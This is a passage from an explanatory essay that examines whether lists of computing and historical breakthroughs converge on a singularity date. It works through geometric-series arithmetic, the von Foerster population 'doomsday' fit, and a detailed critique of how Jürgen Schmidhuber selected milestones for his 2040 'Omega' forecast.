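# Does the timing of computing breakthroughs point to a singularity?

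## What it means for breakthroughs to converge on a date

Several scientists and futurists have argued that the major advances in computing, or in all of history, arrive faster and faster, and that the speed-up is regular enough to point to a particular year. They list these advances, or milestones, with their dates and measure the gap between each milestone and the next. If the gaps shrink fast enough, infinitely many of them would fit before a definite year. This pattern is called convergence, and the year is the convergence date. Infinitely many breakthroughs can't really happen in a finite time, so by that date either the pattern breaks or change becomes so fast that ordinary expectations about the future no longer hold. People who expect a drastic change of this kind often call it "the singularity".

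### Where the word comes from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally, for instance by becoming infinite. The word entered discussions of technology through a conversation between the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memoir written after von Neumann's death, Ulam (1958) recalled them discussing how technology and ways of life kept changing faster, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. Ulam gave the idea one sentence in a long memoir and did not propose a curve or a date.

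The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularized the term and changed its meaning. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) observed that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of normal progress. Vinge considered the creation of minds more intelligent than human ones to be the essence of the singularity. He took the mechanism from the statistician I. J. Good, who had argued in the 1960s that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a cleverer one, a process Good called an "intelligence explosion". Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. He based this largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware and did not use a list of milestones.

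The word "singularity" therefore covers two claims. The timing claim, which lists of milestones bear on, is that the dates of earlier breakthroughs converge on a point. The explosion claim is that machines that improve themselves will set off runaway progress. Either could be true without the other, since a self-improving machine could arrive after centuries of steady progress, and a list of milestones could converge for reasons unrelated to machines. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010), counted nine meanings of the term in the literature and judged that historical data on the rate of change can probably neither support nor refute an intelligence explosion. Hutter, in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), defined a singularity as an infinite change of some observable quantity in finite time, whereas an intelligence explosion requires only that intelligence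 rise rapidly far beyond the human level.

### The arithmetic of shrinking gaps

In an invented example, milestones fall in 1600, 1800, 1900 and 1950. The gaps are 200, 100 and 50 years, so each is half the one before. If the halving continues, the next gaps are 25, 12.5 and 6.25 years, and so on, which puts the next two milestones in 1975 and mid-1987. As more of these gaps are added, their total gets arbitrarily close to 50 years but never exceeds it, so the convergence date is 2000.

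The general rule is short. Let each gap be *r* times the previous one, with *r* between 0 and 1, and let the latest gap be *g*. The time left is the sum

S = gr + gr² + gr³ + …

Multiplying every term by *r* gives the same series without its first term, so rS = S − gr. Solving for S gives

S = gr / (1 − r).

With *g* = 50 and *r* = 0.5 this is 50 years, as before.

The convergence date depends heavily on *r*. If the last gap is still 50 years, raising *r* to 0.6 increases the time left to 75 years, and raising it to 0.9 increases the time left to 450 years. If *r* is 1, the gaps stop shrinking and there is no convergence date. Estimating *r* from a few rough dates therefore gives a rough convergence date, and the error is much larger when the gaps shrink slowly.

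Gerald Hawkins's "mindstep equation", described by Sandberg, uses this formula almost literally. Hawkins took mindsteps to be fundamental shifts in human thought, and each gap between them is a quarter of the one before. The first step falls around 30,600 BCE, and later ones fall in 1543 and 1926. The gap between those two is 383 years, so the time left after 1926 is 383 × 0.25 / 0.75, or just under 128 years, and the series converges in 2053. Sandberg notes that the equation is based on only five data points.

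The same sum appears in arguments about self-improving machines. Hutter quotes a version by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who supposed that computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work. Once machines of human ability do the research, the first doubling takes two years. The machines then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. All of these doublings fit into four years. Yudkowsky's ratio of one half follows from an assumption about how research works, whereas Hawkins took a ratio from past dates.

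### Why shrinking gaps are not enough

A list with shrinking gaps may or may not converge, depending on how the gaps shrink. The word "exponential" causes a lot of confusion on this point.

Exponential growth is growth with a constant doubling time, and its rate does not become infinite on any date. Suppose the milestone rate, the number of milestones per year, doubles every century. If the first century brings one milestone, the second brings two, the third four, and the fourth eight. The gaps between milestones keep shrinking, but the total number of milestones is still finite at the end of every century.

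In another list, each gap between milestones is half the previous one. Both lists below start at year 0 and have a first gap of 100 years.

| Milestone | Year, if each gap is half the last | Year, if the rate doubles every century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 150 | 158 |
| 3 | 175 | 200 |
| 4 | 188 | 232 |
| 5 | 194 | 258 |
| 6 | 197 | 281 |
| 7 | 198 | 300 |

The halving list never gets past year 200. The exponential list continues forever, and its billionth milestone arrives around year 2990. The lists differ in the ratio of each gap to the one before. In the halving list this ratio stays at 0.5. In the exponential list it starts at about 0.58 and climbs to 0.71, 0.78, 0.82 and on towards 1, so the gaps shrink by a smaller proportion each time. The lists look much alike over the first two or three milestones, and real dates are uncertain enough to hide the difference for longer.

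The confusion arises because the gaps in the halving list do shrink exponentially from one milestone to the next, though not from one year to the next. Vinge's phrase "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control" is clear in ordinary speech, but an exponential curve has no date at which it runs away. Sandberg reports that Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose plot of historical milestones a later section examines, concluded that the rate of paradigm shifts doubles every decade. Taken literally, that is exponential growth, which yields no convergence date.

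The curve that belongs to a constant ratio is a hyperbola, and the proof takes two lines. Stand at any milestone and let *x* be the time left until the convergence date. That time consists of the next gap, call it *h*, plus all the gaps after it:

x = h + hr + hr² + … = h / (1 − r).

So the next gap is h = (1 − r)x, a fixed share of the time left, and the milestone rate is one divided by the gap:

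rate = 1 / ((1 − r)x).

In the invented list, the 1950 milestone comes 50 years before the convergence date and *r* is 0.5, so the next gap should be 25 years, which matches the list. The rate of milestones is therefore proportional to 1/*x*, where *x* is the time left, a pattern called hyperbolic growth. The rate doubles each time *x* halves and goes to infinity as *x* approaches zero. The point where a fitted formula becomes infinite is called its finite-time singularity.

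Feedback can produce the same curve. Sandberg gives a standard growth equation in which a quantity X, such as knowledge, grows at a speed proportional to X raised to some power. With a power of 1, growth is exponential and X always stays finite. With any power above 1, X reaches infinity at a finite date, and a power of 2 gives exactly the hyperbola above. Faster-than-exponential growth is not enough for a convergence date either, because some curves grow faster than any exponential but never reach infinity at a finite date, such as one in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

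None of this means that anything in the world would become infinite. Hutter thinks the laws of physics will probably prevent a singularity in the strict mathematical sense. Sandberg compares the infinities in growth models with those in theories of gravity, which physicists take as signs that the theory no longer applies. On that reading, a finite-time singularity is still informative, because even a formula that fits the data well must fail before the date of the singularity. Growth could then level off or collapse, or some new process could take over, and the formula can't be used to predict which.

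### How to read the plots

People who make the timing claim usually present it as a graph with logarithmic axes. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent multiplication by the same factor, so the distance from 1 to 10 is the same as the distance from 10 to 100.

A semi-logarithmic plot has a logarithmic vertical axis and a linear time axis. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on this plot because each doubling takes the same number of years and adds the same height. Hyperbolic growth appears as a curve that gets steeper as it approaches the date at which it would become infinite.

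A log-log plot has two logarithmic axes, and here the horizontal one usually shows the time left before a chosen date. The hyperbola becomes a straight line on this plot. If the vertical axis shows the milestone rate, the line has a slope of −1, so the rate is ten times higher when a tenth of the time is left. If it shows the gaps between milestones, the slope is +1. An exponential curves and flattens out near the chosen date, because nothing special happens to it there. But somebody has to choose the date before drawing the graph. A wrong date bends a true hyperbola, so authors can try different dates and keep the one that makes their points line up best. Some of the straightness in the published graph then comes from that search.

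Graphs of this kind often include a number called R², which measures how closely a curve follows the points. To calculate it, one divides the sum of the curve's squared misses by the sum of the points' squared distances from their average, then subtracts the result from 1. A perfect fit gives 1, and a flat line through the average gives 0. On logarithmic axes, a high R² is easy to get when the data cover a vast range. If the curve typically misses by a factor of two and the values are spread evenly over a factor of a million, R² is still about 0.97. If the values cover only a factor of ten, the same misses reduce R² to roughly 0.

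A more basic limit is that R² measures how well the curve fits points the author already had when choosing it. Only later points can test a forecast that the pattern will continue.

### A close fit that failed

World population is an unusually clean test. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) argued in *Doomsday* that a larger human population might grow faster per head, because people communicate and form coalitions against nature. Fruit flies in a bottle, by contrast, compete as they become crowded, so their growth slows. If human growth per head is proportional to the number of people, total growth is proportional to the square of that number, and population follows a hyperbola.

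They fitted a curve of this type to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. The best version was

N = 179 billion / x^0.99,

where *x* is the number of years left before the singularity. The exponent is so close to 1 that the curve is almost a plain hyperbola. Each doubling of the population takes about half of the time left, so the doublings behave like milestones with *r* = 0.5. The typical deviation was about 7%, over nearly two thousand years. The singularity fell late in 2026, give or take five and a half years, and the authors put Friday, 13 November in their title.

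The date also seemed stable. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that, with the evidence of their times, Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. New data also fit the hyperbola for a while. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) quotes the economist Javier Birchenall, who found that the hyperbola beat conventional projections through the 1960s and 1970s. As late as 1987, Stuart Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*.

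By then the mechanism had been failing for about twenty-five years. The Slovenian news report *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026* quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who places the highest population growth rate of all time in the early 1960s, just after the paper came out. World population stayed close to the curve for decades because it had previously been above it. It fell below the curve only around 1993, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). The formula gives about 27 billion people for the start of 2020, whereas the actual figure in 2026 is about 8.3 billion, according to the Slovenian report.

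Von Foerster and his coauthors may not have meant the date seriously. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, thinks they did not, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Their paper ends with a plea to halve the birth rate, which has since happened. But they also defended their mathematics when critics called it absurd, and textbooks still cited the equation at face value into the 1980s. Whether or not they were joking, the equation did fit the data, and people who trusted the fit to continue were wrong.

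The fit also did not settle the date as firmly as the margin of five and a half years suggests. The web article *End of the world in 2026?* invites readers to move the singularity to about 2100 and raise the exponent to 1.17, which also follows the population data reasonably well. The starting point matters too. Birchenall calculated that an observer in 200 BCE, extrapolating from Neolithic trends, would have expected today's population by the year 1000, which makes the story about Charlemagne less impressive than it sounds. A different formula can do as well without any singularity. Sandberg reports that the economist Robin Hanson fitted two million years of world economic output with a sequence of exponential growth modes, and that a hyperbola fitted the data less well.

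Population was also an easier case than breakthroughs. The estimates were rough, but they all measured the same thing, and von Foerster and colleagues discarded those that seemed to be copies of one another. Anyone counting breakthroughs must first decide which events to include. Hutter warned about this kind of data selection when discussing Kurzweil's plots, and credited the point to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who has himself drawn up a converging list of computing breakthroughs.

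## Schmidhuber's list of computing breakthroughs, 1623 to 1990

Schmidhuber made the list while working at IDSIA, an AI laboratory in Lugano, Switzerland. His best-known invention is long short-term memory (LSTM), a neural network for speech, text and other sequences that he and Sepp Hochreiter published in 1997. The list fills less than a page at the end of a technical paper about learning machines that are optimal in theory. Having described the machines, Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, asked how long they would take to have their full effect, and looked for an answer in the "greatest moments in computing history". He chose four:

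- 1623: Wilhelm Schickard builds the first mechanical calculator. Blaise Pascal and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz follow with machines of their own.
- 1834–1840: Charles Babbage develops the concept of a programmable computer.
- 1931–1941: Kurt Gödel and then Alan Turing work out the limits of proof and computation, and Konrad Zuse completes the first working programmable computer.
- 1990: Tim Berners-Lee creates the World Wide Web.

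The gaps are roughly two centuries, one century and half a century, so each breakthrough seems to arrive in about half the time the previous one took. Schmidhuber extrapolated that the next radical change would arrive by 2015, followed by faster and faster revolutions until an "Omega point" around 2040. He took that phrase from the Jesuit thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin.

### How the guess became firmer

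In 2003 Schmidhuber hedged almost every step of his argument. He called the exercise a "very naive and speculative guess driven by wishful thinking" and wrote only that the list "seems to suggest" a pattern. He said "optimists" should expect a radical change by 2015, and he qualified even that change with "(if any)".

Three years later, Schmidhuber dropped most of the hedges. At the start of *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), he presented the same four milestones and wrote that he had "observed" the pattern in 2003. He wrote that "we should expect" the next radical change by 2015, and that the remaining revolutions "should converge" between 2030 and 2040. He also named the pattern, and USI's *Juergen Schmidhuber*, his profile page at the university in Lugano, refers readers to "Schmidhuber's law".

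The milestones and their dates were the same in both papers. The halving rule gives 2040, not 2030. To reach 2030 from the same dates, each gap would have to be about 0.44 times the one before.

At the end of the 2006 paper, Schmidhuber warned that he might be noticing the patterns that suit him. He was born in 1963, so he could not expect to live long past 2040, and he would very much like to witness Omega. He also wondered whether such lists merely reflect how people remember the past, which a later section discusses.

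### What four dates can show

If each gap is exactly half the one before, the milestones fall in 1640, 1840, 1940 and 1990, then in 2015, mid-2027, late 2033 and late 2036, and the dates converge on 2040. This is the invented example from the previous section moved forty years later. The real dates are close to the first four. Babbage and the Web fit almost perfectly, 1940 falls within the range for Gödel, Turing and Zuse, and Schickard is only 17 years early.

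The fit is less impressive once one counts how much Schmidhuber could adjust. Any converging list of this kind follows the formula

Tₙ = Ω − A·rⁿ,

where Tₙ is the date of milestone *n* (counting from zero), Ω is the convergence date, *A* sets the scale and *r* is the ratio of each gap to the one before. Here Ω is 2040, *A* is 400 years and *r* is 0.5. With three adjustable numbers, the formula passes exactly through any three dates whose gaps shrink, whatever the dates refer to. Only the fourth date tests anything. Another way to see this is that four dates have three gaps between them, and three gaps give two ratios. The whole test is whether those two ratios agree.

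Whether they agree depends on which years are chosen from Schmidhuber's ranges. The table uses 1623 and 1990 throughout and includes both ends of each range. The average ratio is the geometric mean, which is the square root of the product of the two ratios.

| Babbage | Gödel, Turing, Zuse | Gaps in years | Ratios | Next milestone | Convergence date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1834 | 1941 | 211, 107, 49 | 0.51, 0.46 | 2014 | 2036 |
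| 1840 | 1941 | 217, 101, 49 | 0.47, 0.49 | 2013 | 2034 |
| 1834 | 1931 | 211, 97, 59 | 0.46, 0.61 | 2021 | 2056 |
| 1840 | 1931 | 217, 91, 59 | 0.42, 0.65 | 2021 | 2054 |

In the first row, the average ratio is 0.482. The last gap is 49 years, so the time left after 1990 is 49 × 0.482 / 0.518, or about 46 years. In the last row, the average ratio is 0.521 and the last gap is 59 years, which leaves 64 years.

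The choice of date for Babbage hardly affects the forecasts. Schmidhuber counts Zuse's machine and Gödel's theorem as parts of one milestone, but dating it by the theorem instead of the machine delays Omega by twenty years and the "2015" breakthrough by seven or eight. The ratios between successive gaps also no longer agree. With 1840 and 1931, the gaps shrink by more than half and then by only about a third. Extrapolating from the more recent ratio puts Omega in 2099.

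The convergence date also depends on which machine counts as the first computer. Schmidhuber has long argued for Zuse's, but his *Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks* (2022) also describes the main rivals, including ENIAC, the much faster American machine of 1945–46, and the "Manchester baby" of 1948, which kept both its data and its program in electronic memory. If Babbage stays at 1840, the convergence date moves to 2026 with ENIAC (1946) and to 2023 with the Manchester machine.

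A good match means little when the person making the list also chooses the events. Two dates placed at random between 1623 and 1990 have about a 1.5% chance of producing shrinking gaps and two ratios that agree to within 0.05, as in the first row of the table. That would be mildly interesting for a single pair fixed in advance, but a dozen candidate events make 66 possible pairs, and about one of those should match this well by luck. Schmidhuber's own history dates more than a dozen events in the period. This is only a rough guide, because real events don't scatter evenly.

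### The missing fifty years

The biggest choice in the list is to skip from 1941 to 1990. Schmidhuber acknowledges this in a parenthesis, where he calls the move from relays to tubes, then to single transistors, and then to chips with large numbers of transistors "rather predictable, incremental progress". The skipped years include the point-contact transistor (1948), the integrated circuit (1958), the internet's packet-switched predecessor ARPANET (1969), and the microprocessor (1971).

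With Babbage dated to 1840 and Zuse to 1941, the gaps between the breakthroughs on Schmidhuber's list are 217, 101 and 49 years. Adding just the transistor (1948) and the integrated circuit (1958) changes the gaps to 217, 101, 7, 10 and 32 years. They get longer after 1948, so they do not converge on a date. Someone who relied on this expanded list would conclude that computing had a burst of breakthroughs in the 1940s and 1950s and then slowed down.

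Adding only ARPANET, a direct ancestor of the Web, makes the gaps 217, 101, 28 and 21 years. They still shrink, with an average ratio of 0.46, but Omega moves a quarter of a century earlier, to 2008, which has already passed.

The early part of the list is just as fragile, because the long gap before Babbage depends on Schmidhuber's omission of punched-card looms. In his 2022 history, he credits Joseph-Marie Jacquard and others with these looms, which he describes as the first commercial program-controlled machines, built around 1800, and suggests that these people may have been the first modern programmers. Adding Jacquard to the list would split the first gap into 177 and 40 years, followed by a gap of 101 years.

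He also merges events unevenly. He counts Gödel's theorem, Turing's theoretical machine and Zuse's real one as one breakthrough. Listed separately, they would produce two five-year gaps followed by one of 49 years.

### Is there a rule behind the selection?

This would matter little if Schmidhuber had a rule that picked out only these four milestones. The best candidate is to count new ideas, not better ways of building the same thing. In *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI*, he writes that "a switch remains a switch", whether it is a relay, a tube or a transistor.

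A serious argument supports that remark. Gödel, Turing and others described universal machines, which can carry out any computation if they have enough memory and time. Zuse's computer of 1941 was universal, apart from its limited storage, so every later computer does what Zuse's could in principle have done, only faster and with more memory. The speed-up also followed a fairly regular course. Kurzweil, in *Turing's Prophecy*, traces Moore's law, which he states as a doubling of computing speed and density every 18 months, back to the card-based machines of the 1890 US census. If he is right, the transistor and the microprocessor continued an old trend. Before looking at any dates, a historian could have decided to leave out inventions that only made computers faster or gave them more memory, and that rule would exclude the transistor, the integrated circuit and the microprocessor.

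It would also exclude the Web, which is a system of linked documents that ordinary computers exchange over an existing network. The Web doesn't let those computers compute anything they couldn't compute before. Without it, Schmidhuber has three milestones, and three dates are too few to test the pattern.

If the Web belongs on the list because it changed the world, the transistor and the microprocessor belong there too, and the older entries look doubtful. Babbage never built his programmable machine. Gödel's theorem mattered greatly to logicians in 1931 but had no effect on daily life.

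A third possibility is to count the developments that surprised people. Schmidhuber comes close to this in the same 2006 paper, where he separates "trivial" predictions, which extend a trend, from revolutions that hardly anyone expects. He notes that very few people in 1985 foresaw the Web. Steady hardware progress would not count, because people could predict it.

For almost half of the missing fifty years, though, nobody could have relied on Moore's trend, because Gordon Moore first described it in 1965. steve.blog's *moores law over 125 years* (2023) points out that the people who built the earlier machines didn't know they were on a predictive curve. The same post follows Kurzweil in treating the succession of hardware technologies as five "paradigm shifts", so Kurzweil and Schmidhuber, who both believe in accelerating progress, disagree on whether these changes are revolutions or routine.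 The pace also increased. Moravec (1998), in *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, estimated that the computing power $1,000 could buy rose a thousandfold between 1900 and 1940 and a millionfold between 1940 and 1980, so nobody extrapolating in 1941 would have predicted the later growth.

So each rule explains some of the choices, but none of them gives exactly this list. When Schmidhuber (2012) updated the 2006 paper for a book on the singularity, Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello replied in the same volume that he had "tendentiously picked" advances to match the kind of AI he worked on. Their complaint about the selection is correct, and their own mistake supports it. They nominated IBM's question-answering system Watson as the greatest AI achievement of the new millennium and doubted that progress in neural networks had anything to do with human language,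 but the most fluent conversational systems now run on neural networks. Their mistake shows that informed people disagree about which recent events are milestones, and that some of them turn out to be badly wrong.

Schmidhuber had another reason to expect something around these dates. According to THOCP, a website on the history of computing, people extrapolated Moore's law to estimate when machines would match human brains, most often getting about 2020, and this estimate motivated him to study computer science. The site adds that by 2041, a century after Zuse, the fastest computers should outperform brains by a factor of a million. Schmidhuber mentions in both papers that the hardware forecast roughly agrees with the milestone dates. But someone who already expects machines to overtake brains in the first half of the century will find a list that converges in 2040 more convincing than one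 that converges in 2008, so the agreement adds less support than it appears to.

### What happened to the 2015 breakthrough

In his forecast for 2015, Schmidhuber was confident that any upheaval would involve universal learning algorithms and the kind of search used in his Gödel machine.

A universal learning algorithm, in his sense, comes with a mathematical guarantee that it will do well in practically any environment that follows computable rules. A Gödel machine is a program that rewrites itself, but only after proving that the change is worth making. It works like this:

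1. The program starts with some ordinary method for solving problems. It also has a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, its goal and whatever its designers know about the environment.
2. While the ordinary method gets on with the task, another part of the program searches systematically through possible proofs.
3. The search looks for a proof that switching to some new piece of code will bring more expected reward than continuing to search.
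4. When it finds such a proof, the program makes the switch. The new code can replace any part of the old, including the part that searches for proofs.

The major advances in AI came instead from systems that learned by adjusting huge numbers of connection strengths a little at a time to improve their results, without having to prove that any adjustment was optimal. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, won the ImageNet image recognition competition. In 2015 DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated Fan Hui, a professional Go player. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the network design behind most later language models, and in 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT.

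Schmidhuber's 2003 forecast was wrong about which methods would succeed. He wrote that the time had come for optimal search among programs, as opposed to the "limited space of reactive mappings" that traditional methods such as feedforward neural networks explore. AlexNet is a feedforward neural network. He acknowledges the outcome in the 2022 history, where he writes that mathematically optimal AIs are "not yet practically feasible" and that practical AI relies on suboptimal techniques such as deep learning. A version from December 2025 repeats this.

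The date is harder to judge, but it could reasonably be called a success. Deep learning transformed AI within a few years of 2015, and Schmidhuber's laboratory contributed to it. By his account, neural networks from his groups were on more than three billion devices by 2015–2017, for tasks such as speech recognition and translation. In the 2006 paper, he had also praised practical networks like LSTM alongside the optimal machines. A sympathetic reader could say that he correctly expected a revolution in machine learning around 2015, though it came through a different method.

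But almost any date would have looked like a good prediction. *Deep Learning in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2025), a physics text unconnected to the argument, includes a timeline of AI with entries for 2006, 2012, 2014, 2015, 2020, 2022 and 2024. Every year from 2006 to 2024 is within three years of one of them. If Schmidhuber had predicted 2009, his supporters could have pointed to deep belief networks (2006), and if he had predicted 2021, they could have pointed to ChatGPT (2022).

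Deep learning also might not qualify for the list by the standards Schmidhuber applied to earlier events. He set aside fifty years of faster hardware as predictable, but deep learning owed much of its success to faster hardware. Graphics chips finally made it practical to train large networks with methods that were decades old. Schmidhuber attributed the 1997 win of IBM's Deep Blue over the chess champion Garry Kasparov to a fast computer running "a fairly standard algorithm", and one could describe AlexNet in much the same way.

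Dating breakthroughs by when the ideas appeared fits the pattern even less well. Babbage and Gödel are on the list for ideas that had no practical effect until long afterwards. By that standard, modern AI goes back at least to 1990–91, when, according to Schmidhuber, his group in Munich published several of its basic principles. That coincides with the Web and leaves no breakthrough for 2015. If breakthroughs are dated by public effect instead, ChatGPT in 2022 is at least as strong a candidate as anything in 2015.

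Schmidhuber seems to have lost interest in the date. As early as 2006, he published a second timeline, covering all of human history, on which the next points were about 2020 and 2031. In January 2012, three years before the breakthrough was due, he gave a talk, *When creative machines overtake man* (Schmidhuber, 2012), in which he divided the time left before Omega by four at each step instead of by two, as he had before. The milestones in that talk jump from 2000 to 2030, and those in his 2022 history jump from about 1990 to about 2030.

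The halving scale has milestones 200, 100, 50, 25 and 12.5 years before 2040. Dividing by four instead of two leaves only those at 200, 50 and 12.5 years, which removes 2015 and also 1940, the date of the computer. These later timelines cover much more than computing, and Schmidhuber did not present them as a correction of the 2003 list. Still, a reader who saw only the later timelines would not know that he had expected a breakthrough in 2015.

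His comments on AI since then also suggest that he thinks the main event is still to come. In 2017 he wrote in Scientific American's *Falling Walls* that an AI as smart as a small animal was still a few years away. In the December 2025 version of his history he wrote that AI works well only "behind the screen", for tasks such as writing programs or summarizing documents, and that no robot could yet do the work of a plumber.

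A forecast is very hard to prove wrong if it has no rule for what counts. If something important happens near the date, the author can count it as the predicted event. If several things happen, the author can choose among them, and if none seems important enough, the author can say that recent events are hard to judge, as Schmidhuber reasonably did in 2006. His words "if any" also allowed for no breakthrough at all. Only the prediction about universal learners and Gödel machines could clearly fail, and it did.

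### The next date

Under the halving rule, the next breakthrough should come in mid-2027 and rank with the programmable computer or the Web. That date is no more certain than the others. The four combinations of years in the table above put it anywhere from 2024 to 2038.

The forecast also depends on which breakthrough is used for 2015. If it was AlexNet in 2012, the gap after the Web was 22 years, and halving that gap puts the next breakthrough in 2023 and Omega in 2034. If it was ChatGPT in 2022, the gap was 32 years, which puts the next breakthrough in 2038 and Omega in 2054. Both choices are easy to defend, and neither puts a breakthrough in 2027.

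Schmidhuber's later timelines also have a point at about the same place, 13 years before Omega. With Omega in 2040 that would be 2027, but he gave roughly 2030 in the 2022 history and roughly 2029 in the 2025 version. He notes that many people expect cheap AIs to have the power of a human brain by then. He also expects that in the "not-too-distant future" someone will build low-cost robots that people can talk to and teach much as they teach a child. Those robots would make a better test than "a radical change", since people could agree on whether such robots exist. To test the timing, someone would have to commit to one year and one description before that year arrives.

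There may not be many more chances to test the pattern. After mid-2027, the predicted gaps between breakthroughs are about six years, then three, then a year and a half. Schmidhuber counted ten years of work by Gödel, Turing and Zuse as a single milestone, and another milestone that long could cover everything from late 2033 to Omega.

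## The same pattern stretched over human and cosmic history

Schmidhuber's 2006 paper, which firmed up the computing forecast, ends by extending the halving rule to the 40,000 years since modern humans began to spread across the world. He assumes Omega falls in 2040 and counts backwards in lifetimes of 80 years, an age that many people reached throughout recorded history even when the average was much lower. The first date is 2⁹, or 512, lifetimes before Omega, and each later date is half as far from Omega as the one before. He matches each date, or slot, with "essential historic developments", meaning the subjects of the major chapters in history books. He puts the error at "not much more than 10 percent".

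The table applies the 10 percent to the time left until 2040, because otherwise the margins would not shrink along with the gaps. It also shortens his descriptions.

| Lifetimes before 2040 | Slot | Developments | 10 percent band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 38,900 BCE | Modern humans spread from Africa | 43,000–34,800 BCE |
| 256 | 18,400 BCE | Bow and arrow | 20,500–16,400 BCE |
| 128 | 8200 BCE | Agriculture, permanent settlements | 9200–7200 BCE |
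| 64 | 3080 BCE | Writing, first high civilizations | 3590–2570 BCE |
| 32 | 520 BCE | Greek democracy and science, major Asian religions | 780–260 BCE |
| 16 | 760 | Printing in China, spread of Islamic culture | 632–888 |
| 8 | 1400 | A huge Asian empire, guns, Renaissance, Reformation and more | 1336–1464 |
| 4 | 1720 | Enlightenment, first steam engines | 1688–1752 |
| 2 | 1880 | Combustion engines, electricity, germ theory | 1864–1896 |
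| 1 | 1960 | Commercial computers, spacecraft, structure of DNA | 1952–1968 |
| 1/2 | 2000 | Personal computers, the Web | 1996–2004 |
| 1/4 | 2020 | (still to come in 2006) | 2018–2022 |

Some of the matches are very good. Athens became a democracy around 508 BCE, Thomas Newcomen built his steam engine in 1712, and the launch of Sputnik and the discovery of DNA's structure both came within eight years of 1960. The bow and arrow is probably the worst match. Archaeologists in South Africa have found what appear to be stone arrowheads more than 60,000 years old, about three times the age of the slot.

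### How easy it is to match a slot

On a logarithmic scale of time before 2040, every halving takes up the same length. Each band runs from 0.9 to 1.1 times the slot's distance from 2040, so the bands cover this share of the scale:

ln(1.1/0.9) / ln 2 ≈ 0.29.

An event placed at random on that scale would therefore match some slot 29% of the time. If "not much more than 10 percent" means 15 percent, the chance rises to 44%. With a tolerance of one third, the bands around the slots touch, so every date in history matches.

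Most slots hold several events of quite different kinds, including inventions, empires, religions and intellectual movements, and a slot appears to match if any of them fits. If each slot had only one event, chosen in advance, eleven matches in a row would be remarkable even with a 29% chance of each. But with five randomly placed candidates per halving, a slot gets at least one match 82% of the time. With ten, it gets one 97% of the time, and all eleven past slots get a match about two times in three. The oldest slots have far fewer entries, but their dates are also much less certain.

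Long developments are even easier to match. A development must touch a band if its start is at least 1.64 times as far from 2040 as its end, because the gaps between bands are too narrow to contain it. A Renaissance dated from 1300 to 1600 meets this condition.

The slot for 1400 shows how loosely Schmidhuber applies the tolerance. He assigns nine developments to it, and three fall inside the band: the Chinese fleets of the early fifteenth century, the first European voyages of exploration, and Western printing, which he dates to about 1444. The Renaissance can't miss. The other five fall outside:

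- The empire stretching "from Korea all the way to Germany" must be the Mongol one, which Genghis Khan founded in 1206 and which reached its greatest extent around 1279.
- Chinese soldiers had guns by the thirteenth century.
- Gunpowder is older. Historians usually place its invention in the ninth century, much closer to the slot for 760.
- Martin Luther began the Reformation in 1517, which misses the slot by 18 percent.
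- The Scientific Revolution misses by 22 percent if it began with Copernicus's book of 1543.

Schmidhuber says he is listing the subjects of major chapters in history books, but his list omits major events that fall between the bands. No band covers the years from 1896 to 1952, which include both world wars, the Russian Revolution and the atomic bomb. Another gap, from about 260 BCE to 632 CE, contains the entire western Roman Empire and the beginnings of Christianity. A fair test would date the chapters of a particular history book before drawing the bands, but Schmidhuber doesn't name a book.

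### Two scales in one paper

The lifetimes also do not match the computing list in the same paper's introduction. The computing milestones follow a scale of 400, 200, 100, 50 and 25 years before 2040, whereas the lifetimes give 320, 160, 80, 40 and 20. Both scales halve at each step and end in 2040, but the computing intervals are 25 percent longer, a difference more than twice the stated error, so Schickard, Babbage, Zuse and the Web all fall between the bands of the human and cosmic timeline.

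Schmidhuber works around this without comment. He dates the Web to 1990 in the introduction but at the end assigns it to the slot for 2000. For the quarter-lifetime slot, 2020, he refers readers back to the introduction, where the prediction is for 2015. If a match on either scale counts, the bands cover 58% of history.

The scale depends on the length of a lifetime, and 80 years is only one reasonable choice. A lifetime of 100 years would reproduce the computing scale. A lifetime of 70 years would move the 1400 slot to 1480 and the 1720 slot to 1760. The band around 1480 would include Western printing, Columbus and Luther, and 1760 is a common starting date for the Industrial Revolution. The 70-year scale would lose some good matches, including Greek democracy, but a list-maker could find replacements.

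### Dividing by four from the Big Bang

A later timeline, near the end of Schmidhuber's *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022, revised December 2025), covers the whole history of the universe. He says there that earlier patterns of this kind covered millennia at most. But Kurzweil had already plotted one covering billions of years, and Korotayev re-analysed the evidence for acceleration on that scale in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018).

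The new rule starts with the 13.8 billion years since the Big Bang and repeatedly divides by four. The first division gives about 3.5 billion years, which Schmidhuber matches with the origin of life. The next are roughly 860 million years (mobile, animal-like life), 216 million (mammals), 54 million (primates), 13 million (hominids), 3.4 million (stone tools), 840,000 (controlled fire) and 210,000 (anatomically modern humans). After that, the timeline enters the period the lifetimes already covered, and several of the same developments reappear at different dates. The table gives the exact figures, which Schmidhuber rounds.

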